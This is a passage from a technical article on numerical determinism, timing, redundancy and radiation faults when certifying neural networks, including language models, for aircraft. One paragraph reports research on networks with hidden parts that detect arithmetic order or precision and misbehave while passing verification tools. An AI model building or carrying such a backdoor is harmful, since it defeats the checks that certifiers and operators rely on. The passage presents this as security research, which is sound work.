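| Way of splitting a sum | Only if the split changes | Yes, if they split differently |
| Batch size | Yes, if the load changes it | Yes, if they use different sizes |
| Compiler | No, for a single build | Yes, if the builds differ |
| Number format | No, if the format is fixed | Yes, if the formats differ |
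| Processor type | No | Yes |

### The same prompt a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models on shared servers give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes. The server processes a user's request together with whatever other requests arrive at about the same time, and their number varies. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would repeat its outputs, but no user can see or control the others' requests. In the notation introduced earlier, y = f(x, h), the batch size is part of the hidden state h. Engineers often blame atomic addition instead, which the company considers mostly wrong because a language model normally uses no atomic additions when it runs. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave identical bits a thousand times in a row.

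To test this, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", which is also correct because Queens is part of the city.

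The company then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that the original routines caused the variation, although testing a single prompt can't show how often answers vary in general.

The new routines always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary routine might form four groups of 250 because that number of groups keeps the cores busy. The batch-invariant routine always uses groups of 256, so it forms three full groups and a last one of 232.

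The fix made the server slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention routine. The company had put little effort into speed, so these times probably overstate the slowdown.

### Different hardware and number formats

Batch-invariant routines make one computer consistent with itself but don't make two types of GPU agree. Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the combined effect of several changes in hardware and settings. They ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which covered two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the AIME 2024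 mathematics competition:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(The paper lists some of the zeros as tiny numbers such as 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, presumably a rounding error in calculating the standard deviation.)

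The first two models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, varied most. In BF16, the length of their answers also varied, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figures are large partly because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a test with 500 problems, the spread for the first model was about 1 point in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32. FP32 reduced the variation in almost every case but did not eliminate it on the larger tests.

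Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16. Depending on the model and the test, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. Repeated runs within each format gave identical bits, so the models had repeatable output in the sense used here. But an operator who ran a different format on each of two servers would get different answers to many of the same prompts.

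Outputs with different text sometimes gave the same result. On a set of programming tasks, one model wrote identical programs in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. But on school mathematics problems, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. These models have at most 7 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to the largest models.

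Cooper and colleagues investigated why a network's output differs between GPUs. Much of the software for running networks uses autotuning, which times several versions of a routine on the local computer and keeps the fastest. The researchers ran this search for nine typical matrix sizes on three types of GPU, and the same version was fastest on all three for only three sizes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for one of the nine sizes, because two versions were almost equally fast. Autotuning can therefore cause variation on one computer even if every version of the routine is repeatable.

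The researchers also found differences between GPUs that the hardware did not cause. One model's software automatically inserts the current date into the prompt, and when tests ran past midnight, the new date caused outputs to diverge between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect. Engineers replaying a cockpit assistant's advice could also mistake a changed prompt for a hardware effect if the software adds the time or the aircraft's position to the prompt without recording it.

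### When rounding can change a decision

Suppose a network gives each option a score and picks the highest. Let z₁ be the leading option's score on one computer and z₂ the score of any rival. On a second computer, rounding changes the scores to z₁′ and z₂′, but no score moves by more than e. In the worst case, the leader drops by e and the rival rises by e, so

z₁′ − z₂′ ≥ (z₁ − e) − (z₂ + e) = (z₁ − z₂) − 2e.

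If the lead z₁ − z₂ is greater than 2e, the right-hand side is positive and the second computer must pick the same option. If the lead is smaller, the choice may change.

If each of a sign reader's scores differs by at most 0.001 between two computers, the top class's lead over the next can change by at most 0.002. For a clear image, "do not enter" might score 7.314 and the next class 2.102. That lead of 5.212 is far above 0.002, so both computers will report the same sign. For a blurred image, the top two scores might be 4.2071 and 4.2058, and a lead of 0.0013 is too small to guarantee agreement. Engineers can calculate the lead for every test image and count how many fall below 0.002. Those images need attention anyway, because their top two scores are nearly equal.

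Similar reasoning applies to a network that outputs a number. In the invented cruise-altitude example, two computers differed by 0.0004 feet, and the display rounded the altitude to the nearest thousand. If the difference never exceeds 0.001 feet, the displayed altitude can change only when the output is within 0.001 feet of a halfway point such as 36,500. If outputs are spread evenly, about two in a million suggestions fall that close, and the crew could then see 36,000 on one computer and 37,000 on the other.

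To use the rule, engineers need a value for e. The largest difference they see in testing is only an estimate, since an untested input might produce a larger one. Numerical analysis gives a guaranteed limit for a single sum. If a unit adds n products wᵢxᵢ, its rounding error is at most about

n × u × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

in any order of addition, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for FP32. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the limit is 0.003, so two computers can differ by at most 0.006 at that unit. The next layer may magnify the difference, and a worst-case limit for a deep network can become so large that hardly any lead exceeds it. Real errors are usually much smaller because many of them cancel.

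Rounding is much more likely to change a long generated text than a single classification, because the model makes a new choice for every token. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the top two tokens had scores within 0.001 of each other at roughly 1% of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of such a near-tie, independently of the others, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance. A near-tie doesn't always change the token, but when it does, the two computers continue from different inputs, so the rule gives no further protection.

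Measurements by Du and colleagues support this explanation. With one small model, BF16 and FP16 gave different text on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where the texts diverged, the top token's median lead over the second was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. On the problems where the texts agreed, the median lead at a matched step was about 5.9.

In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one BF16 run. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Converted back to scores, these probabilities put "know" ahead by ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125 in the first run and the two words almost level in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a difference of one rounding step in one score may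 have been enough to change the word.

### A dedicated aircraft computer

Most of the variation in these experiments comes from conditions that an aircraft maker can hold constant. A sign reader with a dedicated computer always runs the same build in the same number format and processes one camera image at a time. If its routines use no atomic additions and always split their sums in the same way, it will produce the same output bits every time it receives the same image.

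A few sources of variation can remain in such a design, including autotuning if the software repeats the search whenever the computer starts. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes how GPU software runs an exhaustive search of this kind while the program is in use. The report notes that developers could instead make the choice when they build the software, but this would tie the build to one hardware configuration and a limited set of data layouts.

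The batch size can also vary without other users. Suppose a traffic detector first marks everything that might be an aircraft and then classifies the marked areas together in one batch. The batch size would depend on how many objects are in view, so a bird could change the last digits of an aircraft's score. Designers could prevent this by always processing the same number of areas and filling the unused places with blanks.

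A language model on board needs more care because its software may process a long prompt whole or in pieces, and may reuse stored results. Thinking Machines Lab found that both can change the order in which numbers are added. An assistant that sends its questions to a shared server on the ground has none of the advantages of a dedicated computer.

Even a repeatable network may output different bits after maintenance staff replace its computer with one with a newer chip. This matters especially for aircraft with redundant computers that compare their outputs.

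### Evidence from the training computer

Developers usually test a network first on the computer that trained it, but the aircraft will almost certainly use a different one. Cima and colleagues estimate that a network that finds objects in six 12-megapixel images per second can need around 10 trillion operations per second. They say ordinary processors with certification evidence are too slow for this. GPUs are fast enough, but their makers treat scheduling details as trade secrets, and Daedalean could not get the information it needed even after signing legal agreements. Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the designer can configure and inspect.

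EASA's objective LM-06 requires that converting the model for the aircraft not degrade its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must also document every transformation made during the conversion.

Some of these transformations change far more than the last digits. Developers often export a network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and a second program then translates the file for the aircraft's computer. Cima and colleagues warn that an operation may have the same name in both programs but treat the edges of an image differently, use different default settings or require the input in another encoding. If one program takes the colours of each pixel in the order red, green, blue and the other takes blue first, the network will receive a red sign as blue, an error too large for any rounding allowance to cover.

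Quantisation is a deliberate change that replaces a network's floating-point numbers with small integers so that it needs less memory and runs faster. With 8 bits and weights between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 apart. A weight of 0.0173 is 2.2 steps from zero, so the developers store it as 2, which stands for 0.0157, about 9% less than the original weight. Pruning goes further by removing weights that seem to contribute little, and developers usually train the network more afterwards. After either change, the network on the aircraft differs from the one the developers first tested.

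Cima and colleagues distinguish several degrees of agreement between the trained network f and the aircraft's version g:

- If g(x) = f(x) for every input, all the evidence for f also applies to g.
- If g(x) stays within a known distance of f(x) for every input, results carry over with a margin. By the margin rule, this includes every classification with a large enough lead.
- If g is close to f only on average, the overall accuracy may carry over, but g could still be badly wrong on a few inputs where f was right.

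They think exact agreement is probably unreachable in practice, and they warn that even the weaker conditions can be hard to prove when both the hardware and the software change. They suggest measuring the properties that matter directly on the aircraft's computer and using the comparison with the trained network as a check. The assurance argument then depends less on the training computer, which runs very large software. In April 2021, TensorFlow, one of the most popular training programs, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone.

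Testing on the aircraft's computer is slow because that computer only has to keep up with a live camera. At six images per second, a test set of one million images takes about two days, which is manageable, but 100 million would take more than six months. Developers could shorten this by splitting the images among several copies of the computer.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft ED-324 standard also has developers integrate the implemented model into the wider system or software and then assess whether it is faithful to the trained model, because tests of the individual items can't establish this.

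### Proofs about real numbers

Formal proofs cover the inputs between test points, but most describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that such a proof may be correct and still not hold for the deployed network. They call a verification tool theoretically sound if its proofs hold for exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network's arithmetic.

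In one of their examples, the double-precision sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, which is also the exact answer, so a tool could correctly prove that the result is at least 1. If the deployed network adds the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. A more precise tool doesn't help, because the error is in the deployed network's arithmetic, not in the proof.

Szász and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. They built networks with hidden parts that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in response. Such a network can behave well in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs on one type of computer. None of the verification tools they tested detected this. If an aircraft maker buys a trained model from a supplier, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not rule out a hidden part of this kind.

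Rounding can also invalidate proofs for networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers and used a tool called MIPVerify to prove that small changes to an image could not alter its class. They searched for failures in three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until the tool could only just prove that its class was stable.
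2. They had the tool find the altered version of that image that came closest to changing class.
3. They made random changes of less than a millionth to that version until the running network misclassified it.

They found such failures with several ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and GPUs. Each way had its own pattern of rounding errors, so they had to search each one separately for failures.

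These images were unusual because Jia and Rinard had adjusted their brightness to bring them to the edge of what the tool could prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), however, reports failures for unaltered test images, within the range of changes that a certificate had declared safe. The failures come from deliberate searches for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes, so an aircraft is unlikely to meet such an input by chance. They still matter for certification because an applicant who offers a proof is claiming that no exceptions exist.

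Engineers can repair a proof by leaving room for rounding. Suppose a suggested turn rate must never exceed 3 degrees per second. If the deployed network's output is always within 0.001 of the exact value, it is enough to prove that the exact value never exceeds 2.999. The error limit has to be guaranteed for every possible order of addition, or for the one order the aircraft's computer uses. This would also expose the trick with 2⁵³, because numbers that large make the guaranteed error greater than 1, so the proof would fail. For deep networks, the necessary margin may be too large for a useful proof. The proof tool's own rounding needs attention too, since Jia and Rinard note that other researchers have seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results.

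### Fixing the arithmetic

The most direct control is to fix the order of every addition when developers build the software. Cooper and colleagues did this for the matrix multiplications in language models. Their routines use no autotuning, and they use ordinary multiply-and-add instructions instead of tensor cores. These instructions follow a published standard and give the same bits on every chip. The routines split each sum based only on its length and combine the parts in a set order. Three generations of GPU produced identical bits in all seven test cases.

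LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan, Li and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 to save memory but does the arithmetic in FP32. In the same seven cases, it never gave identical bits on all three GPUs, although the differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. LayerCast therefore makes the margin rule's e very small, while a fixed order makes it zero. The fixed-order routines were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but they don't cover attention and some other steps, so those could still differ between GPUs.

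Increasing precision in only part of a network helps less reliably. Du and colleagues recalculated the final scores in FP32 whenever the top two were within 0.001 of each other. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. When they extended FP32 to earlier layers, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. Rounding the scores to steps of 0.001 before comparing them had no effect, probably because the change of format typically moved a score by much more than that, about 0.026.

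Computers add integers exactly as long as the total fits in the available space, so after quantisation a unit's sum is the same in any order and on any processor. Many quantised networks still switch back to floating point between layers, so designers have to fix the rounding there too. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network. Such a proof must be about the quantised network, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites work showing that verification methods designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantised ones.

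For a small network, a code generator can write the whole calculation as plain loops with the weights as constants. In an example from Cima and colleagues, convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image, takes four nested loops around one line that multiplies and adds. A reviewer can see the order of every addition, provided the compiler does not rearrange the code. GPU software instead produces many specialised versions of the same operation, which Cima and colleagues say people are unlikely to be able to review. The simple version makes poor use of a GPU's parallel cores, so it suits a cruise-altitude network much better than one that searches camera images for traffic.

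Developers can then run a fixed set of inputs on the aircraft's computer and store the outputs bit for bit. They repeat the run whenever they change the compiler, a library or the chip. If every bit matches, they have good evidence that the arithmetic is the same, although an untested input could still reveal a difference. If any bits differ, they can compare the size of the differences with the leads in the test set to see which decisions might have changed.

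## Execution time, redundant computers and memory faults

Even when matching output bits show that the arithmetic hasn't changed, the answer may arrive too late, or a fault may alter the weights in flight. Engineers also discuss these as problems of determinism. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and separately list "the determinism of end-to-end response times" among the implementation issues they leave aside.

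### The longest a network can take

A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take to run on a given computer, for any input and any state of that computer. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres during a one-second wait for a braking command, so a correct command can come too late.

Tests alone rarely establish the WCET. The car benchmark *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) scores safety-critical tasks by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. At 30 images per second, this measure would allow a late result about every 33 seconds. To guarantee a limit that no run can exceed, engineers calculate it from a model of the processor.

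This calculation suits feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass once from input to output. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 units needs 5,000 multiplications whether the image shows a runway or fog. Execution time can still vary slightly, for example because of a branch that replaces negative sums with zero. It varies more in designs like the traffic detector described earlier, which do extra work for each object in view.

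In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues calculated such limits for an image network based on GoogLeNet. Their tool, ACETONE, turns a trained network into plain C code. A second tool calculates an upper limit on the time each layer takes, and these limits add up to 2.90 × 10¹⁰ processor cycles. Even at a billion cycles per second, that is 29 seconds for one image.

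Spreading the work over four cores reduced the bound by only 8%, to 2.68 × 10¹⁰ cycles. Two layers that the team did not split account for about 83% of the single-core total. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

### Delays from other programs

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. If a read takes 4 cycles from the cache and 200 from main memory, a million reads take between 4 million and 200 million cycles, depending on what the cache holds. On a multicore processor, a program on another core can slow the network down, without changing its arithmetic, by pushing its weights out of a shared cache or occupying the connection to main memory.

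Aït-Aïssa and colleagues account for such interference by adding a margin to every bound, but they don't calculate how large the margin should be. When they ran the code on a four-core chip, the cores slowed each other heavily while loading the input, and one later layer took far longer than usual in one of ten runs. They couldn't compare these times with their bounds, which were for a different chip because the analysis tool doesn't support the one they ran the code on.

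### What the authorities accept on multicore processors

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of certification authorities, addressed interference in its position paper *Multi-core Processors* (2016), known as CAST-32A. The paper was not official policy, but EASA and the FAA later issued official guidance in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), also called AC 20-193. All three documents take their definition of determinism from DO-297, a standard for computers that several aircraft systems share. Under this definition, determinism is the ability to produce a predictable outcome, based generally on the preceding operations and data, where the outcome "occurs in a specific period of time with repeatability".

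This definition combines predictable output with bounded execution time. It doesn't require a program to take the same number of cycles on every run. The authorities accept that cores delay each other, provided that the applicant meets these objectives:

| What the applicant must do | Level A or B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Document the processor settings that the software needs to meet its timing requirements | Yes | Yes |
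| Find the channels through which programs can interfere, and verify the remedy | Yes | Optional if the safety analysis does not require partitioning |
| Verify that total demand does not exceed the chip's resources | Yes | No |
| Verify that all the software works and finishes on time in the final configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and contain failures inside the processor | Yes | No |

The highest software level on the chip determines which column applies, so a level C network that shares a processor with level A software would have to meet the full list. If all the software on the chip is level D or E, the guidance doesn't apply.

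The main control is time partitioning, which gives each program a fixed allowance of processor time. In the invented cruise-altitude example, the network took 40 milliseconds alone and up to 95 under load. Designers might allow it 100 milliseconds if they can show that 95 is the limit. Under the FAA definition, partitioning is robust if no program exceeds its allowance, however busy the other cores are. Rapita Systems points out that engineers of single-core computers understood the term to mean freedom from interference, which scheduling alone can't guarantee on multicore chips. The network may still run at less than half its normal speed, so its allowance has to cover the slowdown.

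Applicants who verify robust partitioning of both time and memory may test each program separately. Otherwise, they must keep everything else running while they test any program still exposed to interference. The FAA prefers tests on the actual chip to simulation because the mechanisms that cause interference are proprietary.

### Graphics processors

The same lack of published detail makes GPUs harder to analyse. In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) call static timing guarantees for GPU software an open problem. They derive a bound on the worst-case execution time of one block of parallel work, but they assume that memory requests never delay each other, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also had to take their timing details from a simulator.

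Bakita and Anderson, in *The Advantage of the GPU as a Real-Time AI Accelerator*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers make timing harder to guarantee by assuming, for example, that an urgent task cannot interrupt another on a GPU, when GPUs have supported such interruptions since 2016. GPU cores are also likely to have separate paths to memory. These are good reasons to expect shorter delays, but an applicant still needs an upper limit on the delay, and Bakita and Anderson criticise NVIDIA for disclosing so little about scheduling.

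Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well GPUs prevent two networks from slowing each other down. They first found the highest rate at which each network, running alone, never missed its deadline. They then ran one copy at that rate while gradually increasing the rate of a second copy. On a large data-centre GPU, the first copy of a medium-sized network missed many deadlines without partitioning, but almost none when each copy had its own hardware partition. A larger network missed some deadlines even with hardware partitions.

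Power limits caused a different problem on a small embedded board, the Jetson Orin Nano. Running two networks pushed it close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock suddenly dropped to about half speed. On a board with a higher power limit and a fixed clock, the networks barely affected each other. The FAA's guidance covers this type of fault by requiring applicants to identify energy-saving features that change the clock speed while software runs.

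Even these good results are only measurements and don't prove a bound. Martín and colleagues confirmed each rate with three batches of 1,000 runs. If no run in 3,000 is late, the true rate of late results could still plausibly be one in 1,000, or one every 19 seconds at 52 images per second.

The operating system and drivers of the processor that starts each GPU task can also cause delays. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) removes these delays by keeping the whole processing loop on the GPU, though competition for the GPU's cache and memory remains. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) describes a custom chip that goes further by following a schedule of memory transfers fixed when the developers compile the network. The schedule can be fixed in advance because a feed-forward network reads the same weights in the same order every time.

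Benito, Trompouki and colleagues note in *Comparison of GPU Computing Methodologies for Safety-Critical Systems* that certified aircraft systems already use GPUs to draw cockpit displays. They adapted certified graphics software to run a prototype avionics task, because the usual GPU programming languages can't be certified. For neural networks, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues judge that the industry isn't yet ready to install dedicated accelerators. Small and medium-sized networks on ordinary cores are therefore likely to come first.

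### Text generators

A language model runs its network once for every token, so its time depends on the length of the answer. If processing the prompt takes at most P, each token takes at most t, and the answer has at most N tokens, then

T ≤ P + N × t.

If the model takes at most 300 milliseconds to process the prompt and 20 milliseconds to generate each token, a 40-token answer takes up to 1.1 seconds and a 400-token answer up to 8.3 seconds. Without a cap on the number of tokens, there is no useful bound on execution time, because nobody knows in advance when the model will stop.

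Asking a model to be brief does not cap the length of its output. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a model told to keep to 128 tokens produced about four times as many as it did under a hard cutoff. A hard cutoff does cap the length, but it can remove the last step of an emergency checklist. Designers can avoid this by having the model select a passage of approved text, since selecting one takes only a few tokens.

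The cutoff should count tokens instead of seconds. If software stops the model after two seconds, a busy computer will produce a shorter answer to the same input than an idle one.

The time per token also needs a guaranteed limit. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran each of three language models 300 times for each driving scenario and set each deadline at the slowest run's time. The deadlines ranged from 186 to 613 milliseconds. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, it has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300. The project also included a routine to handle missed deadlines. In an aircraft, a watchdog timer could alert other software when no answer arrives in time, but it can't supply the missing answer, so a fallback function has to take over.

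### Computers that check each other

Aircraft often run the same function on two or more computers, called channels, and compare the results. In lock-step, the simplest arrangement, identical cores run the same software on the same inputs, and hardware compares their outputs. CAST exempts lock-step processors from its multicore guidance because they have no shared cache or memory to cause interference, and the comparison would expose any interference that occurred. With three cores, the system can outvote a faulty one and continue.

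Separate computers are harder to keep in agreement. In *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems*, Poledna, Burns and colleagues describe replica determinism, the requirement that replicated components deliver their outputs in the same order within a given time interval. According to the description of the book *Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Systems*, identical inputs do not guarantee consistent outputs, and fly-by-wire aircraft controls are among the systems that rely on redundancy.

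Scheduling is one reason redundant channels can give their networks different inputs. Suppose each channel has one task that updates the altitude from 1,000 to 1,020 feet and another that runs the network. If the update finishes just before the network starts in one channel and just after it starts in the other, the first network uses 1,020 feet and the second uses 1,000. Neither channel is faulty, and each network always gives the same output for the same input.

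Rounding is another cause when the channels have different processors. Suppose the sign reader brakes the aircraft if its score for "do not enter" is at least 0.5, and the two channels compute 0.50004 and 0.49997:

| What the channels compare | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bit of the score | Disagree |
| The score, within a tolerance of 0.001 | Agree |
| The decision to brake | Disagree |

A bit-exact comparison would report a fault on nearly every image here. A tolerance avoids these false alarms but misses any real fault that changes the score by less than 0.001. The tolerance also doesn't help if the channels apply the threshold first and compare only their decisions, because two decisions of "brake" or "do not brake" can only match or differ.

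A better design exchanges the scores and applies the threshold once to an agreed value. With three channels, each can take the middle score. If the third channel is faulty and reports 0.93, the middle score is 0.50004, and both healthy channels brake. But a faulty channel may send different values to different channels. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure, and *In-ConcReTeS* illustrates it with inconsistent sensor readings. If the third channel sends 0.93 to one healthy channel and 0.10 to the other, their middle scores are 0.50004 and 0.49997, and the two channels disagree again. The channels therefore need to exchange extra messages to check that they all received the same values, which takes time.

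Agreement on inputs matters even more than agreement on scores. In the invented cruise-altitude example, raising the aircraft's weight by 0.1% moved the suggestion by more than 5,000 feet. Two channels with slightly different readings of the aircraft's weight could disagree by that much, and a tolerance wide enough to accept the difference would miss almost all faults. If the channels first agree on one reading and then use the same build on the same type of processor, with fixed arithmetic, engineers can again compare outputs bit for bit. Both channels may still produce the same bad suggestion, because they share any design errors.

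### Flipped bits in stored weights

Cosmic rays produce particles that can flip a stored bit. The effect on a network depends on which bit flips. The weight 0.0173, quantised earlier to the integer 2, has the 8-bit pattern 00000010. Flipping the last bit gives 3, which represents about 0.024, and the network will probably behave much as before. Flipping the first bit gives −126, or about −0.99. The damage can be far worse in FP32 format, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.0173 into about 5.9 × 10³⁶. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations in which single flips in the highest-order bits of the weights drove networks to near-random output.

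In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), researchers put a chip running a small neural network in a neutron beam. They counted 492 flips in its 262,144 bits of weight memory after 1.18 × 10¹¹ particles per square centimetre. Dividing the first number by the last gives the memory's cross-section, a measure of how easily particles upset it:

492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm².

Multiplying the cross-section by the particle rate in service gives a failure rate. A common planning figure for cruising altitude is 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ flips per hour, or one in 40,000 flight hours. The network used 3.9% of the memory, so a flip would hit one of its bits about once in a million hours. A network with 10 million 8-bit weights in equally sensitive memory would have a flip about every 130 hours, although many of these would do little harm.

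Error-correcting memory is the usual protection against flipped bits. It stores extra check bits, each of which records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. After a flip, the groups that no longer match their check bits identify the bit to restore. The common version, which *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies to network weights, corrects one flip in a word of memory and detects two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the wrong bit.

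Larger bursts are common enough to matter. The simulation in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes that about a third of particle strikes flip more than one bit, with an average of 2.65. Memory designers can store neighbouring bits in different memory words, so that a burst causes several correctable errors instead of one uncorrectable error.

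*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes another approach, which is to simulate bit flips during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. This requires less energy and chip area than radiation-hardened hardware. It reduces the effect of a flip but does not detect the flip.

A flipped weight stays wrong until something restores it, so the damaged computer may repeat the same wrong output and pass a repeatability test. In a frozen network, software can catch this by regularly comparing a checksum of the weights with a stored one and reloading the weights if the two differ. A network that learns in flight has no fixed weights to check. The neutron researchers had the same difficulty, so they switched learning off during their measurement to avoid mistaking learned changes for radiation damage.

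Bit flips are truly random, and aviation certification can already address them as a hardware issue. The hardware guidance in the FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022) doesn't cover such radiation effects, but applicants may address them in their hardware certification plan. The draft ED-324 standard, as SAE International and EUROCAE presented it, also treats randomness as a property of the hardware. It classes graphics processors and memory devices as "random hardware" and the deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

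This division determines how much a second computer helps. If relevant bit flips occur independently in each of two identical channels about once in a million hours, the probability that both channels have one in any given hour is about one in a trillion. But if the network misreads a particular image of a runway sign, both channels will misread it every time they receive that image.

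## Errors on inputs the network was never tested on

Even when its arithmetic is exact, its answers arrive on time and its memory is intact, a frozen network can still surprise a crew with an error on an input from E, the fixed but unlisted set of inputs it gets wrong. If X is the next input in service, the chance of an error is

p = P(X is in E).

Only X is random here, because it depends on the runway, the weather and the angle of the sun.

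Engineers are also uncertain about p itself. It has a single value for a given network in a given mix of conditions, but they have to estimate it from tests. When they give a limit on p with "95% confidence", they mean that if they repeated their method on many separate test sets, at least 95% of the resulting limits would be correct. Cima and colleagues warn that people often misread the 95% as the probability that the true value lies in one particular interval.

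### Software bugs and network errors

Ordinary software also has a set E. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that a program's surroundings supply its inputs in an unpredictable sequence, so its errors appear at random times even though the errors themselves don't change. Because of this randomness, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) objects to the usual contrast between "random" hardware failures and "systematic" software failures. Engineers need probabilities for both.

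Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the software faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Hidden errors that appear by chance are therefore not new. But engineers can see in the landing-gear alarm's code where its behaviour changes, and they cannot do this for an image network. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) note in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that a network's output can also change abruptly between two nearly identical images.

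Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose that these values run from 0 to 1, and that one unit reads all of them with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Someone then changes every value by 0.004, about one brightness step of an ordinary camera, always in the direction that raises the unit's sum. The sum rises by

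786,432 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 31.

If the changes go up and down at random instead, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.035 (0.004 × 0.01 × √786,432). A person would see no difference between the images in either case.

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to cause an error. Gariel and colleagues, who worked on a camera system for detecting other aircraft, argue that no attacker could systematically alter large parts of an image of open airspace. That seems reasonable for a civil traffic detector, and ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to produce the most harmful combination of pixel changes by chance. But haze and low sun change many pixels together, so the effects of natural changes don't always cancel out as those of random noise do.

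### What a test score guarantees

Generalisation is how well a network performs on inputs it was not trained on. To measure it, engineers freeze the network, collect n new inputs and count the errors. If the inputs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as in service, each test is like tossing a coin that comes up "error" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error rate p̂ is likely to be from p:

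P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

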